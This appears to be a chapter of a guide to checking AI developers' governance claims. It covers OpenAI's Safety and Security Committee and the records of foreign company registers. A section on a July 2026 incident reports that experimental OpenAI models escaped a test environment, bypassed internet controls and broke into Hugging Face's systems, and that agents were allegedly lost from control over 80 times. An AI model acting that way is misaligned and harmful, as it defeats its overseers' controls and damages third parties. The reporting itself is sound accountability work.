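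OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and the business moving together. This has some merit, since a parent's board that rarely hears about the business may oversee it badly. Directors have different legal duties on each board, and those who sit on both must attend yearly training on the difference. The chief compliance officer of OpenAI Group, the company they oversee, gives the training with outside lawyers.

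Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power would be effectively meaningless if these directors were loyal mainly to the company. That power could even protect them, because large investors such as Microsoft can't vote in a rival board. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk. A rule can serve both nonprofit control and takeover defence, and the charter can't show which mattered more to its drafters.

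The figures in the table come from OpenAI's announcements and from *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that campaigners published a year after the agreement. Better evidence will be available in 2027, when both organisations file their annual reports in Delaware. A checker can buy both reports and compare the lists of directors.

### What the committee can stop

Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board, must stay off OpenAI Group's board, but the committee's other members may serve on both. Inside Philanthropy names Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone as members, and both also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. At least two of the four known members sit only on the Foundation's board.

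The chair can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives what that board receives, including anything extra on safety. This gives him a good view of what the directors know, but no way to find out about a problem that managers don't tell them about.

Directors of a PBC normally balance profit against other interests, but under Article III of the charter, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. When deciding whether to delay a dangerous model, for example, they may not count the revenue that stockholders would lose. The rule also covers SSC members' work on the committee.

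Not For Private Gain had warned in a May 2025 letter that without special wording in the charter, the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission. Article III addresses that objection only for safety decisions. The group mentions lobbying as another area where the company's commercial interests could conflict with the mission.

The Foundation's warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the SSC favor speed over caution. Article III bars directors from weighing stockholders' financial interests. On a plain reading, that includes the Foundation's interest in the warrant, because the Foundation is a stockholder. A director could still argue that the money serves the mission because a richer Foundation would do more for humanity.

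The rule's scope depends on what counts as a "safety and security" issue, which OpenAI has not publicly defined. Releasing a model that can carry out cyberattacks clearly qualifies. A Pentagon contract is less clear, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the SSC reviewed the one it signed. Outsiders also don't know who at OpenAI decides which matters go to the committee.

The committee's power to stop a release depends on two unpublished documents. The first is a written consent dated 15 September 2024, thirteen months before OpenAI Group was formed. The second is a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, which is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

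Under the memorandum, the approval right must be consistent with "current practice" before the restructuring. OpenAI hasn't described that practice in enough detail for an outsider to know what the committee could approve or refuse. The word "effective" is also unclear. It could mean that nothing goes ahead without the committee's agreement, or that the company has promised to follow the committee's advice, which would have much the same result.

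An approval right also differs from a power to halt because it requires the company to ask first, while a committee that can only halt releases has to learn about one in time and then act. OpenAI told the attorney general that the committee has the power to halt as well, even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. That would allow the committee to be stricter than OpenAI's written safety policy.

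The promise about halting covers the release of models or AI systems. The consent also lets the committee oversee and review how OpenAI develops models, but the published extracts don't include a power to stop a training run or an internal test. The committee might have that power under the contract or through its right to require other safety measures. A company that says its safety committee "can halt releases" has not claimed that the committee can halt dangerous work before release.

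The committee's powers can also change without the public knowing, so a checker would need to confirm them every year. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority, and must promptly hand over the contract and any material amendments, but it doesn't have to publish either.

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Rob Bonta announced concessions that would ensure "safety will be prioritized". But the memorandum only determines who makes safety decisions and what they may consider. It can't guarantee that safety will be prioritized.

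OpenAI's published safety policies don't fill the gap. The main one, the Preparedness Framework, explains how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI did not update it between April 2025 and September 2026, so it did not reflect the split between the Foundation and OpenAI Group or the committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law SB 53 and a European code of practice. This policy is stronger evidence than the older one because OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking it. But it covers less, since it applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases to outsiders.

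### Has the committee used its power?

The best public evidence is Kolter's own testimony on 12 May 2026 in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that in many other cases it had asked for information or more data before its final review and a delay followed. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

*Not For Private Gain* rates OpenAI "compliant" on this point. The testimony makes it hard to argue that the committee has no influence, because its members looked at models before release and asked for more evidence, and the company waited.

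It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a dispute. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept. Kolter's quoted answers don't include the names of the models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them.

The dates of the two requests would help most. If the requests came before 28 October 2025, the committee was acting under the old structure, in which the nonprofit ran the whole business, so they would show nothing about the contract with OpenAI Group. A request from 2026 would at least show that the new arrangement works when both sides agree. The committee's minutes should contain the dates, but the minutes are private.

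In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework. The pause is not evidence of the safety committee's power, because managers can decide on such a pause on their own. To credit the committee, a checker would need a statement or document showing that the committee required the pause.

### Promises with a deadline

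Most of OpenAI's commitments have no end date, so a checker can only say that no breach is publicly known. A few have a timetable, but some, such as the directors' yearly training and the regular meetings with the attorney general's office, happen in private. Two should produce a result the public can see, and Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet fulfilled either.

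| Promise | When due | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board | By 28 October 2026 | Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 |
| A public report on progress toward the mission | At least once a year | None by September 2026, and unconfirmed since |

The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and attend OpenAI Group's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, and was later a trustee of Anthropic's Trust. *OpenAI Report Card* counts the promise as met but criticizes OpenAI for acting "at the last minute", although the appointment came seven weeks before the deadline.

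OpenAI kept the promise as Delaware's attorney general described it, but may not have kept California's version. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release described a Foundation board with at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who don't serve on the company's board, and Christiano and Kolter meet that condition. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current" director besides the chair. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano's arrival doesn't meet the condition, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board.

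OpenAI's structure page supports the stricter reading, because it describes a second director who will "transition" to serving only the Foundation. But "current" could mean anyone who is a director when the year ends. The practical difference is small, since a transfer instead of an appointment would have left eight of ten Foundation directors on both boards, compared with nine of eleven now. A fair note would record that OpenAI met the promise as Delaware described it and arguably met California's version.

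The second promise is harder to check. OpenAI Group agreed to publish reports "at least annually" that demonstrate progress toward its mission, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC. If the first year began with the restructuring, the report was due by 28 October 2026. But the memorandum doesn't give a date, and OpenAI could argue that the year follows its financial calendar. A missing report in December 2026 would be a good reason to ask OpenAI about it, but not proof of a breach.

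To count as the promised report, a document has to come from OpenAI Group, which made the promise, rather than from the Foundation. It also has to be fully public and cover the mission, so a report on the Foundation's grants would not be enough. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC required safety measures, how much staff and money the committee has, and how the company interprets "safety and security". OpenAI didn't promise that much detail, so leaving it out wouldn't break the agreement.

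### Staffing and the July 2026 incident

A committee of part-time directors needs help to oversee a company that employs thousands of people. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. By September, it had hired mainly for its grants and general operations and still had no chief executive.

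At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this description leaves out the Foundation's duty to oversee safety. But Taylor was answering a question about safety research, and an organization can oversee research without doing any itself.

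The committee may also be borrowing staff from the company. OpenAI Group must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. The contract that sets out the details is not public. *OpenAI Report Card* claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, but the memorandum doesn't mention staff for the committee, so this claim overstates it.

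The Foundation's tax return for 2026 will give its number of employees, but with an extension it may not be due until November 2027. It won't show how many of them work for the committee or how much help the company provides.

These questions became more pressing in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier and had restarted similar tests after fixing a related problem. The group lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety issues.

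The incident is weak evidence of a breach of that rule, because people who care only about safety can still make serious mistakes. To show a breach, a checker would need evidence that directors knew about the risk and let commercial interests influence their decision. It is not publicly known whether the SSC heard about the earlier warnings. The tests also took place before release, when the committee's published powers are least clear.

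Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarizes a report of 26 August in which OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, and that the incident had not affected its products or customers' data. It has also said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation.

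California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of ignoring signs that its AI agents had escaped (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

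The lawsuit provides limited evidence about the committee. The state sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not under the restructuring memorandum, so it isn't accusing OpenAI of breaking that agreement in this case. The complaint names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants but uses "OpenAI" for the two together, so a statement about what "OpenAI" knew isn't evidence that the Foundation's directors or the SSC knew it. The complaint's claims are also allegations, which OpenAI can contest in court.

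The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The two counts may use different definitions or dates. No public document shows how much the safety committee was told, but if it learned only what the public did, it would have missed most of the incidents.

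Christiano joined the committee while these questions were open. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI could settle much of the argument about his committee if it published the 2024 consent and the contract.

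### Safety bodies at other developers

The same test works for any developer that says a safety body supervises its models. A checker should find out whether the body is a board committee or a group of managers, whether its charter is public, and whether it can stop anything or only give advice. The table covers the first two questions for four other developers. It uses the bodies they had described by 2025 or, for Anthropic, in its 2026 registration statement.

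| Developer | Body | Type | Where to read about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Board committee | Registration statement, for its existence and members |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Board committee with a wider remit that includes responsible AI | Published committee charter and proxy statement |
| Google | Responsibility and Safety Council, and AGI Safety Council | Internal groups at Google DeepMind | The company's own safety policies |
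| Meta | Reviews under its Frontier AI Framework | Internal process | The framework itself |

Anthropic's committee is the closest to OpenAI's, because it is a board committee focused mainly on safety. Its legal position is simpler, since it belongs to the board of the company that builds the models and doesn't need a contract to bind another corporation. To find out whether it can block a release, a checker needs the committee's charter or the board resolution that created it.

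Microsoft's committee has a public charter that lists its duties, and responsible AI is one of several subjects it covers. The verbs in such a charter matter most, because a committee that "reviews" a policy or "provides guidance" on it can influence managers, while one that must "approve" a release can stop it.

At Google and Meta, the bodies that oversee the models most directly are made up of employees. The parent companies' boards have audit committees with published charters, but these cover risks across the whole company. Lévesque quotes Google DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly "to benefit humanity". That mission gives its safety councils a purpose but no legal power. Managers can change an internal council's members or close it without telling anyone outside the company. A listed company would normally have to disclose such a change only if investors needed to know about it.

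An internal group can still be effective, since its members may know more about the models than any director, meet more often and see problems earlier. The full board of any of these companies could also stop a release without a safety committee. But with an internal group, outsiders lose a way to check. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, so the first place to look for the group's role is that framework, and the next is the company's proxy statement. If the proxy statement doesn't name the group, a checker can report that the company has not described it to its stockholders there, but not that the group doesn't exist or has no influence.

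## Using company registers outside the United States

A private company in Delaware can keep its accounts and its owners' names private. Some foreign registers publish one or both, often for free, so a developer's subsidiary in London or parent company in Paris may be easier to check than an American company. But foreign registers also leave out private contracts.

### Companies House

Companies House, the UK register, lets anyone search for a company and download most of what it has filed at no charge. The useful documents for a governance check are:

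- notices of directors joining or leaving, due within 14 days
- the articles of association, which do the work of an American charter and bylaws combined
- the annual accounts
- the yearly confirmation statement, in which a private company reports changes in its shareholders
- the list of persons with significant control (PSCs)

A PSC is a person or company that holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the directors, or has significant influence in some other way. The register gives holdings in bands, so an owner with 76% looks the same as one with 100%. US companies no longer have to report such owners, even to the government.

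Filing false information is a crime, but for most of its history Companies House accepted documents with little checking. It gained wider powers to question and reject filings in March 2024, and new directors have had to verify their identity since November 2025. Verification shows that a director is a real person, but it doesn't show whose instructions the director follows.

### The directors of DeepMind's UK company

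Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI developer DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. It is now Google DeepMind, a unit of Google that also includes staff from an older research team, Google Brain. Because a unit has no register entry of its own, the entity to look up is DeepMind Technologies Limited, company number 07386350.

A November 2025 copy of Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists two directors. Kenneth Yi is an attorney whose address is Google's headquarters in California, and Valentine Bohan is a business executive in Dublin. The three founders and three other directors, including the investor Jaan Tallinn, resigned on 24 January 2014, and Yi joined the board the same day.

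Companies House received the notices of those resignations on 3 February 2014, ten days later. Someone who searched the register in the last week of January could have found the old board still listed.

Job titles don't always show who is a company director. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive to become "chairman of Google DeepMind" and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A chairman normally leads a board of directors, but a unit of a company has no legal board, so the title alone doesn't make Hassabis a director of any company. CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, a commercial copy of the register data from May 2026, lists two directors, one living in Ireland and one in the United States. This copy predates the announcement, so checking Hassabis's current position requires a new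 search of the official register.

### Following the ownership upwards

According to an April 2024 copy of the Companies House list of people with significant control, DeepMind Holdings Limited had at least 75% of the votes in DeepMind Technologies and could appoint and remove its directors. It became the controlling company on 4 November 2019, when Alphabet's entry ended.

This doesn't show that Alphabet gave up control in 2019, because a UK company generally has to name only the first company above it that must itself disclose its owners. The next step is to look up that company. Companies House's *DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED*, in a copy from February 2025, lists the company's directors as Yi and Paul Manicle, a regional controller in Dublin.

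DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, which Bohan signed in July 2025, identifies DeepMind Holdings as the sole owner of DeepMind Technologies and Alphabet as the "ultimate controlling party". DeepMind Technologies had only one share, an ordinary share with a face value of a hundredth of a penny and one vote. That rules out an arrangement like Anthropic's, because there was no second share for a trust or the founders to hold.

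The accounts also give some idea of how the company works in practice. In 2024, it earned £1.325 billion from research for other companies in the Alphabet group. Those companies employ its entire workforce and charged it £1.012 billion for staff. Google promised in writing to support it financially for at least another year. Managers give Alphabet's board information on research collaborations and compliance, which the company's own directors then receive too.

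This is a normal way to run a subsidiary, but it makes DeepMind Technologies hard to describe as independent. Its two directors have also delegated day-to-day decisions to management, so they probably do not decide whether a Google model is safe to release.

The directors also repeat Google DeepMind's mission of building AI responsibly. Alphabet has published that part of their report on its website, in DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*. To find out whether the mission binds the company, a checker would have to look for a statement of purpose in its articles of association.

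The 2024 accounts don't mention an ethics board or a safety committee. This is weak evidence that neither exists, because UK accounting rules don't require a subsidiary to describe such bodies. The auditor, Ernst & Young, read board minutes to look for fraud and breaches of law, but gave no opinion on ethics oversight.

### The independence DeepMind sought from Google

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating DeepMind's sale to Google. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, he expected DeepMind to remain a separate entity and to get Google's money and computing power without losing control. 9to5Google relays the magazine's report that the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The contract reportedly gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created,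 and another part of the deal reportedly stopped Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property.

Companies House can't confirm any of this, because companies don't have to file ordinary contracts there. The register does show that the founders lost their board seats when Google took over. If they kept any control, it came from the contract or from Google's willingness to leave them alone, and Google could replace the directors at any time.

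DeepMind then spent years asking Google for more autonomy. *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* (2021), a Wall Street Journal podcast with the reporter Parmy Olson, says Google ended the talks in April 2021. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Verge's summary of Olson's reporting, says one of the founders' suggestions was a legal structure like a nonprofit's. It also says that it was never clear who sat on the ethics board and that oversight later fell mostly to senior Google executives.

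Failed negotiations don't normally leave a filing, but these may have left a trace. In August 2019, during the talks, Alphabet set up DeepMind Labs Limited. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, another commercial copy of register data, lists it as limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shareholders, only members who promise to pay a small sum if it fails. Many British charities and other nonprofits use this form. A liquidator took over in June 2023, and the company ceased to exist in March 2025.

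The form and the dates would suit the nonprofit the founders wanted, but they don't prove that this was its purpose. Companies House's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED* lists only Yi, Manicle and Bohan as directors over the company's life, none of them founders. Menna's copy names Alphabet and then DeepMind Holdings as the controlling company. So even if DeepMind Labs was meant to become independent, it started out under Alphabet's control. A checker could learn more from its articles, which would show whether it could pay profits to its members, and from the full accounts it filed in 2021 and 2022.

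Companies House's *Application to register a company* (2026) has a box to tick if the articles are "restricted", meaning that some provisions are harder to change than usual. If Google had agreed to protect an ethics board's powers in restricted articles, outsiders could have read the articles, and Google would have had to file any amendment.

| Claim | Grade | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet ultimately owns DeepMind Technologies | Settled by a public record | True at the end of 2024 |
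| Hassabis is a director of DeepMind Technologies | Settled by a public record | False in November 2025 |
| Google and DeepMind signed an ethics agreement | Settled only by an unfiled document | Reported in the press |
| An ethics board would control DeepMind's AGI | Settled only by an unfiled document | Reported in the press, current position unknown |

### Mistral and the French register

France's national business register is also free to search. The National Institute of Industrial Property (INPI) runs it and offers downloads of companies' articles, filed decisions and accounts, though smaller companies can keep some or all of their accounts confidential. French companies must give their registration number in the legal notice on their websites, and searching by that number is safer than searching for a common word like "Mistral".

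Mistral AI, the Paris AI developer, is a *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), or simplified joint-stock company. An SAS must have a president, but the law doesn't require a board of directors. The company's articles of association set out any other governing bodies and their powers. Anyone checking a claim about "Mistral's board" therefore has to look in the articles first to see whether the company has one.

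The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML announced in September 2025 that it was investing €1.3 billion in Mistral for about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. Outsiders can read what the committee may decide only if its powers are set out in Mistral's public articles of association rather than in a private shareholders' agreement.

The French register is much less useful for finding out who owns Mistral. An SAS like Mistral files its new articles and the decision to issue shares when it raises money, but it doesn't file a list of shareholders each year. ASML is a listed company, so its announcements and annual reports are better evidence of its stake in Mistral.

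### Who can see beneficial owners in the European Union

Until 2022, the public could look up the beneficial owners of companies in most of the EU. A 2018 directive on money laundering had required every member state to open its register to "any member of the general public". The company Sovim and an individual known as WM challenged this in Luxembourg, and the EU Court of Justice struck the requirement down on 22 November 2022.

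The Court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify some intrusion into owners' private lives, but held that letting anyone online see an owner's identity and holdings went further than strictly necessary. It also acknowledged that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering had a legitimate interest in the information. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days. France kept its register open longer, then limited access to people with a legitimate interest from 31 July 2024.

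A 2024 EU directive turned the Court's remark about legitimate interest into a right of access. The right covers journalists, civil society organisations and academics whose work is connected with preventing money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing. It also covers people who are likely to do business with a company and want to prevent such crimes. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these rules into national law.

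The directive did not restore access for the general public. A reporter investigating suspicious money behind a data centre has a good case for access, but a researcher who wants to know whether a founder still controls an AI company may not, unless the question has some link to financial crime.

Even with access to the beneficial ownership register, a reader might learn little about who controls Mistral. The register lists people rather than companies, and the usual threshold is about 25%, so ASML's 11% stake would not appear. If nobody reaches the threshold or controls the company in another way, French companies name their legal representative instead. A reader who found Mistral's president listed would therefore have to check why before calling him its controlling owner.

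### DeepSeek in the Chinese register

China's National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System is free and covers every mainland company. It shows the legal representative (the person who can bind the company), directors and senior managers, registered capital, and a history of changes. It is in Chinese, so a checker needs the company's full Chinese name, and the site often doesn't load from abroad. Commercial services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha copy the data and draw ownership charts, but a checker should confirm anything important in the official system.

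China's company register lists the shareholders of limited liability companies, so it reveals more about ownership than Delaware's does. In early 2025, the entry for DeepSeek's main company, in Hangzhou, showed that a limited partnership in Ningbo held 99% and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 1%.

Someone who stopped there might report that Liang owned almost nothing. The partnership has its own entry, which names its partners, and any partner that is a company requires another search. The partners' shares don't show who votes the 99%. In a Chinese limited partnership, the general partner manages the business, so a general partner with a tiny investment can control the whole stake.

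The same search can partly test whether the Chinese state owns a stake in DeepSeek. If every ownership chain ends in private individuals, the state had no registered stake on that date. But officials can also influence a company through regulation, contracts or the Communist Party's organisation inside it, and a shareholder list doesn't cover these. China has collected beneficial-owner information since November 2024, but the public can't see it.

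### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

The Chinese register names only the founding shareholders of a joint-stock company, the form that mainland companies take before listing, so later investors may be missing. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, is a joint-stock company. MiniMax, from Shanghai, has a parent in the Cayman Islands, whose register doesn't give the public a list of shareholders. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses fill these gaps and are free on the stock exchange's website.

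A Hong Kong prospectus describes the company's funding rounds and the investors in each, including who backs them, so a checker can use it to find state-linked holders. Zhipu, for example, raised money in March 2025 from investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. A checker should record each such holder's percentage and owner separately before adding any stakes together. Three cities with small stakes may have different aims, and they count as a single block only if they have agreed to vote together.

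Early investors often have vetoes or the right to name a director. Hong Kong's exchange generally requires these special rights to end when the company lists, and the prospectus describes what they were. A 2025 report that a state fund had a veto could therefore be out of date, even if it was correct when published.

A founder group could be a "controlling shareholder" in Hong Kong and still lose a vote, because the term includes anyone with at least 30% of the votes. Several people who have agreed to act together can count as one controlling shareholder. Nasdaq's test for a controlled company requires more than half of the votes.

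MiniMax gives some shares extra votes. Hong Kong lets certain companies do this, up to a limit of ten votes a share, and their stock names carry a "W". On some matters, including changes to the articles of association and the election of independent directors, every share has just one vote. A founder's share of the votes on ordinary matters therefore overstates their power to elect independent directors. SpaceX's Class B stock, by contrast, carries the right to elect most of the board.

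After the listing, anyone with 5% or more of the voting shares must report it to the exchange, usually within three business days, and must report again whenever the holding crosses a whole percentage point. These notices are also free and are the best way to find out whether a state-linked holder has sold.

### The registers compared

The table covers unlisted companies. Hong Kong's Companies Registry is separate from the stock exchange's website and mainly useful for subsidiaries incorporated there.

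| Register | Directors | Owners | Charter or articles | Accounts | Cost and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | In the annual report | No | Yes | No | Basic search free, documents from $10 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Shareholders of private companies, and PSCs | Yes | Yes, with less detail for small companies | Free online |
| France | President and other registered officers | No yearly shareholder list; beneficial owners only for people with a legitimate interest | Yes | Yes, unless the company qualifies for confidentiality | Free online, in French |
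| Mainland China | Yes | Shareholders of limited liability companies; only founders of joint-stock companies | Not online | Companies can withhold the figures | Free, in Chinese, unreliable from abroad |
| Hong Kong | Yes | Shareholders of private companies, in the annual return | Yes | Not for private companies | Small fee for each document |

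## Getting at documents that no register holds

Registers in every country leave out most private contracts and board papers, which often determine whether AI companies' claims about trusts, committees and investors are true. Each document has at least one holder who could release it.

| Document | Claims it decides | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust agreement | How trustees take decisions, who replaces them, who can change or end the trust | The trustees and the company |
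| Investors' rights agreement | Whether investors can veto board decisions | The company and each investor who signed |
| Voting agreement | Whether stockholders have promised their votes to certain candidates | The company and the stockholders who signed |
| LLC operating agreement | Who runs the LLC and who can replace them | The LLC and its members |
| Bylaws | How directors meet and vote, and sometimes which committees exist | The company |
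| Board resolutions and written consents | What a committee can decide | The company |
| Minutes | Whether a board or committee has used a power | The company |
| Contract between related companies | Whether one company's committee can bind the other | Both companies |

Even if a company publishes its safety committee's powers, a checker who wants to know whether the committee has ever stopped a release needs its minutes, because resolutions and contracts show only what the committee may do.

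Operating agreements mattered most at OpenAI before October 2025, when the nonprofit controlled the business through a chain of LLCs and a partnership. Delaware's register showed that the LLCs existed, but not who could dismiss their managers.

When an AI developer keeps a contract private, the other party's filings are worth searching first. Listed companies have to attach their most important contracts to SEC filings, so a supplier or investor may have published the agreement.

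### What the Musk trial made public

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant papers from the other and question witnesses under oath. Most of this material stays between the parties, but the public can normally read what the lawyers attach to their motions or show at trial, unless a judge seals it. Federal court filings are on PACER, the courts' online system, which charges 10 cents a page. The site CourtListener has free copies of many of them.

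The exhibits in Musk's case against OpenAI included emails, diary entries and text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the testimony was more useful for a governance check. Kolter's testimony about two requests for a delay is still the best public evidence that the SSC has used its power. Not For Private Gain cites volume 11 of the transcript, pages 2169 to 2170, in case 4:24-cv-04722, so anyone can look up the surrounding questions.

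*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays a report of a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". The board's written rules could have shown that it was supposed to review new models, but not that an executive had told a colleague one could skip the review.

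The trial also added to the record on Altman's dismissal in 2023. The board said at the time that he "was not consistently candid" with it. Two of the directors who dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about their concerns over his truthfulness. A third, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, testified that he had been thinking about problems with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. This testimony is good evidence of the directors' reasons, but it doesn't prove that they were right.

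The judge dismissed the case after the jury found that Musk had sued too late. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* notes that neither judge nor jury made findings on the substance of Musk's allegations, and that he plans to appeal. A writer can therefore quote the testimony, but not as something the court confirmed.

The two documents that define the SSC's powers were apparently not made public. Four months after the trial, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the nonprofit board's written consent, and the contract was still private.

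California's lawsuit over the July 2026 incident may produce more documents. The state's lawyers can demand the committee's minutes and internal messages, and some could become public as exhibits. If a judge seals them, a news organisation or advocacy group can ask the court to unseal them.

### A stockholder's right to inspect

Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a stockholder can demand to see a company's records. The demand must be under oath and state a purpose connected with the person's interest as a stockholder, such as valuing their shares or investigating mismanagement. If the company refuses, or does not answer within five business days, the stockholder can sue in the Court of Chancery.

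Until 2025 the law did not define "books and records", and judges sometimes included emails. In 2019, for example, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that an investor in Palantir, then a private data company, could inspect emails about changes to its investors' rights agreement.

In March 2025 Delaware replaced this open-ended right with a list. It includes:

- the charter and bylaws, with any agreement they incorporate by reference
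- minutes and other records of decisions by the board and its committees
- material the directors received for those decisions
- contracts that give stockholders a say over the company's decisions, which the 2024 change in the law allowed
- questionnaires in which directors and officers answer questions about their independence

The stockholder must describe the purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity", and each record must relate specifically to that purpose. The company can black out any parts that do not. A court can order other records only if the stockholder shows a compelling need for them and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential. If the company never kept minutes, the court can order a substitute.

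The change affects claims about conduct more than claims about rules. A stockholder can still get the resolution that created a safety committee and the minutes of its meetings, but emails in which managers discussed how to avoid the committee are now much harder to get.

Few outsiders can use section 220 against a private company, because they own no shares. Employees often own shares, but many startups ask them to give up their inspection rights in return for stock. Anthropic is now listed, so anyone who buys a Class A share can make a demand. But curiosity about the Trust would not be a proper purpose, and a stockholder who suspects wrongdoing must show some credible evidence of it. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so section 220 does not apply to it. Texas generally requires a shareholder to have held shares for six months or to own at least 5%.

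A company can insist that a stockholder who wins an inspection keep the documents confidential. The documents usually become public only if the stockholder later sues and quotes them in the complaint. No governance document from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI appears to have become public this way.

### Asking the attorneys general for their copies

OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract behind the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC's) approval right, so a member of the public could request it under the California Public Records Act. The office normally has 10 days to say whether it will release a record, and can take 14 more in unusual cases.

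The main obstacle is an exemption for the attorney general's investigation files, which can apply even after an investigation ends. The office can also withhold trade secrets, legally privileged papers, and records for which the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure.

A requester could argue that the contract is not an investigation file, because OpenAI handed it over under an agreement reached after the office had finished its review. The office could reply that it holds the contract to supervise a charity and may need it for enforcement. The stronger request would name the contract and ask for a copy with confidential passages blacked out, because the law requires agencies to release the parts they can reasonably separate.

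Delaware's records law also excludes investigation files and confidential commercial information. It gives only the state's citizens a right of access, so the office may refuse a request from anyone else.

The attorneys general published the restructuring agreements, but Not For Private Gain had found no records request that had produced the contract by September 2026. Even a refusal would help a checker if it confirmed that the office had the contract, because that would show that OpenAI had kept its promise to hand it over.

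### Confidential draft registrations

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The public could not read the draft, so the announcement showed only that OpenAI said it had submitted one.

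Anthropic (2026) had published a similar notice a week earlier. It named the legal entity, Anthropic, PBC, and the type of stock on offer, but not the number of shares or the price. It did not mention the Trust or the share classes either. SEC rules limit such notices to basic facts about the offering, so it is not suspicious that they leave out governance.

SEC staff can comment on a confidential draft registration statement before competitors and customers can read it. Under the SEC's policy, the company must file the statement publicly at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it presents the shares to investors. If there is no road show, the deadline is 15 days before the date the company wants the statement to take effect. The earlier drafts become public too.

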